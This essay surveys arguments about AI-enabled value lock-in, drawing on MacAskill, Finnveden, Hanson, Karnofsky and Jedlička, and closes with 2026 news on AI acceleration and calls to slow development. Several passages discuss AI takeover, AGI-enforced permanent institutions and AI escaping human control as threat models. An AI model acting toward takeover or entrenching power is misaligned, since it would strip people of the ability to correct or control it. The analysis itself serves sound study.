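Leaders would not need all these powers at the start. A world government that can make itself very likely to survive for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues note that a group could begin with modest stability and decide later exactly what to make permanent.

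If the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last, they have about a 12 per cent chance of staying in power for 20 stages, or more than ten million years. To have any chance of ruling for ever, they would also have to keep reducing the risk with each stage.

The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks the founding of the United States may turn out to be an example. The founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries, and those values could shape the distant future if the United States leads in AI and builds AGI-enforced institutions on them. Very many others would share the credit, though, since each later generation could have abandoned the constitution.

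### What a fall of a third would mean

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If events this century made one of these outcomes 79 per cent likely and the other 21 per cent, the variance would fall by about a third. It would also fall by a third on average if events had a one in three chance of settling the outcome and a two in three chance of changing nothing. The estimate is therefore compatible with two very different prospects, a modest shift in the odds and a real chance of total lock-in.

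The figure is best read as MacAskill's personal judgement, since he does not derive it from a model. It depends on AGI arriving soon and then speeding up technology enormously. Forethought's summary of the argument, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, puts the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" beginning within ten years at over one in three.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

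*The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, an earlier paper by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), measures an event's long-run importance by multiplying three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, persistence is how long the state lasts, and contingency is the share of that duration that would not have happened without the event.

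Fleming's discovery of penicillin shows why contingency matters. Suppose doctors use penicillin for 500 years and would have had it five years later without Fleming. The drug's significance and persistence are both high, but the contingency of Fleming's discovery is only 5/500, or 1 per cent. The width of railway tracks has lasted a long time and could easily have been different, but its significance is low because another gauge would have served about as well.

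The worry about AI is that one event could score highly on all three. But the quantities multiply, so a very low score on any of them makes the event unimportant. An AGI-enforced constitution might last a million years, but if every likely winner would have written much the same one, it would hardly matter who won. MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to thinking and accept that other methods may suit some decisions better. The framework helps in judging both past and future events, whereas the conditions in *Persistent Path-Dependence* are for people deciding what to do now, who need predictable effects.

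### Would copied goals stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that living forever does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software can also last indefinitely, but in practice programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working well.

Finnveden and colleagues can answer part of this. Old firms change largely because new people run them, whereas an AI system could be restored from a backup. But they accept that error correction protects only the stored data. An AI system has to learn about the world to act in it, and if its values are mixed with its other knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning may change them.

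Their remedies work best against random drift. If a few copies in a hundred develop odd opinions, the rest can outvote them. Voting helps much less if all the copies encounter the same persuasive argument and change their minds in the same way. An institution might then go back to the original system, but the original may have no clear answer to a new question. For example, an AI whose goal was to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a digital person who makes a million copies gets a million votes, and either answer could be faithful to that goal.

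A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such questions by banning the research that raises them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might halt philosophy and, in an extreme case, all technological progress. Such bans make stability more plausible but narrow what an institution can lock in. An institution that wants to keep learning has to accept some risk that its values will change, but if it stops, it may be unprepared when it needs a new technology to survive.

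Some people might edit their own minds to fix their beliefs permanently, as MacAskill suggests, but others might use the same technology to change more often than anyone can today. The technology would make society more stable only if the people who chose to stay the same also kept power.

### Rivals and new discoveries

Hanson also objects that immortality does not lead to world domination, since many immortal beings could compete with one another. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson thinks permanent control would require one power to get so far ahead that nobody could resist it, and doubts that AI will progress suddenly enough for this.

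Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive, but gives three reasons why it might end. The first country to automate research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another. Settlements in space might be too hard to attack.

Nobody has good evidence about warfare between stars. In a discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter guesses that there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence will have the advantage. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks defence could keep its advantage once there are no more weapons to invent, but a ruler could never be sure of having reached that point.

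Hanson adds that any power on Earth would have to face expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it matters less to the broader argument, since an accident whose effects lasted a billion years would still be unlike any other in human history.

### Where competition would lead

If competition continues, it could erase the effects of an accident, such as one group's early lead. Hanson points out that values might stop changing because the fittest ones had spread everywhere, without anybody imposing them. If one way of life grows by 0.1 per cent a year relative to another, but starts with a hundredth of its resources, it will catch up in about 4,600 years and then overtake it.

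Finnveden and colleagues reply that values may stop affecting which groups win. An AI can plan a factory or a battle equally well whether its owner wants to spread a religion or protect wildlife, so groups with good AI might all compete equally well. This seems true of skill but not of spending. A society that uses half its wealth to make its members happy will grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything, however good its AI is. The first society's values would be safe from competition only if growth eventually stopped mattering, for instance because every star system had an owner and nobody could seize one.

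Karnofsky describes three possible long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they choose, competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources, or people might deliberately protect a world that keeps changing unpredictably. Karnofsky argues that this century would be exceptionally important if it determined which of these happened. That is a reasonable reply to Hanson, but a weaker claim than the one about constitutions. If unrestrained competition produces the same outcome whoever starts ahead, then whether people restrain it matters much more than which country or company is in front.

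Restraining competition could also lead to lock-in. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* proposes a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. The book accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson warns that an authority strong enough to enforce such a period might itself fix values permanently. Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful that an institution could resist all change except approved kinds, such as change through voting or moral argument. But its designers would have to decide in advance which kinds to approve.

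### Whether anyone could predict the effects

MacAskill's third condition is the hardest to meet. It may matter enormously whether the United States or China becomes dominant after AGI arrives, but someone who knows that it matters still doesn't know which country's dominance would be better a million years later.

He replies that people who worry about extinction already make such judgements. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. On these figures, the chance that our part of the universe would stay empty is at most about one in four. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect which civilisation lives there, so anyone who thinks the long-run value of preventing extinction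 is predictable must be willing to compare civilisations. The same goes for AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation too.

This is a good argument against treating extinction as the only exception to wash-out. It does not work against someone who doubts all predictions about the distant future, who can reject every such comparison. But some comparisons seem easier than others. MacAskill expects a global dictatorship to be worse than most alternatives, partly because people who seize that much power are more likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and partly because nobody could argue with them.

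An accident, such as a chance meeting or a missed flight, can also have permanent effects that nobody could have predicted. Such an event would fail MacAskill's third condition, so it could not guide anybody's decisions, but the outcome would still be contingent.

### An accident or a decision

Most of the mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* require deliberate action, such as building an army of loyal robots and writing a constitution to govern them. Chance has more influence earlier, over who is in a position to write that constitution.

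Suppose three countries are equally likely to gain a decisive lead in AI, and luck determines which one does. If each would impose a different constitution, luck also determines the world's constitution, even though the people who write it act deliberately. If all three would protect much the same rights, luck affects which country is in charge and little else. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that the future is highly contingent. They think people might reach similar conclusions about what is good after enough reflection, or that almost nobody would want to build an institution they could not later change.

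Luck would probably matter most if power were concentrated, since Jones and Olken found that assassinations detectably changed institutions only when the victim was an autocrat. If one person controlled the most powerful AI systems, that person's health and temperament could affect everybody. Any one person's health and temperament would matter much less if hundreds of people had to agree.

Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use equations and simulations to study how a population's norms might change when people use AI frequently. They warn of value lock-in when developers align AI with values that do not adapt as society changes. The values of one decade could then persist because AI systems kept repeating them. At present this looks fairly easy to correct, since companies replace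 their models often, but it would become harder if people who had grown up with those systems no longer saw a need for it.

Some form of lock-in may be likely whatever accidents occur. Karnofsky points out, as do Finnveden and colleagues, that a society without lock-in can adopt it at any time, while a society that has it may never leave. If the chance of adopting it were 0.1 per cent a year, a society would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years and more than a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. An accident might then affect when lock-in happened and what it preserved, but not whether it happened. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never falls towards zero. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if it did, people would already have stabilised at least one thing about their society.

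### People who push back

These arguments are mostly about what technology would allow, and less about how people would react to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička makes this criticism of scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws.

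Some of this resistance has already begun. American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes or corrupting companies' training data. Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it and people who lose their jobs or independence to organise against it. Governments would also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly, so the same technology could lead to different societies.

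Jedlička's main proposal is to distinguish a technological singularity, a threshold in what AI can do, from a "social singularity", an upheaval caused by people expecting that threshold. The upheaval could come first and prevent AI from ever reaching the threshold. A prediction that AI will soon escape human control might then prove false because enough people believed it.

The paper makes a smooth path to any single future look less likely, but it offers historical analogies and plausible mechanisms without estimating how probable they are. Its examples are mixed, since the Luddites' machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. Jedlička also accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or set a society's path permanently.

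Nobody can forecast revolutions well, so public resistance is another way for chance to affect the outcome. It is a weaker objection to lock-in once AI systems do the work of soldiers and police. General strikes and mutinies can bring down governments that need workers and troops, but a government that needs neither has much less to fear from them. If Jedlička's mechanisms are to prevent a permanent order, they will probably have to work before governments stop needing people for these jobs.

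### The pace of AI in late 2026

How much time there is depends partly on how fast AI improves. On 5 November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

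At that rate, a three-month lead is worth nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace. That is far less than in Karnofsky's scenario, where a few months' lead is worth several centuries. Gaining 300 years of progress in three months would require progress 1,200 times as fast. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Karnofsky means science as a whole and METR measured AI models, but they show how much further progress would have to accelerate before a small lead became decisive. METR did not see significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration.

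Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The leading companies have also begun to discuss slowing down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

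OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

Limits like these could reduce the role of luck, but only if every serious competitor kept to them, because a company that made an unexpected breakthrough would then have to stop at the same threshold as its rivals. OpenAI says that when it paused training of its most capable models in September, it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.
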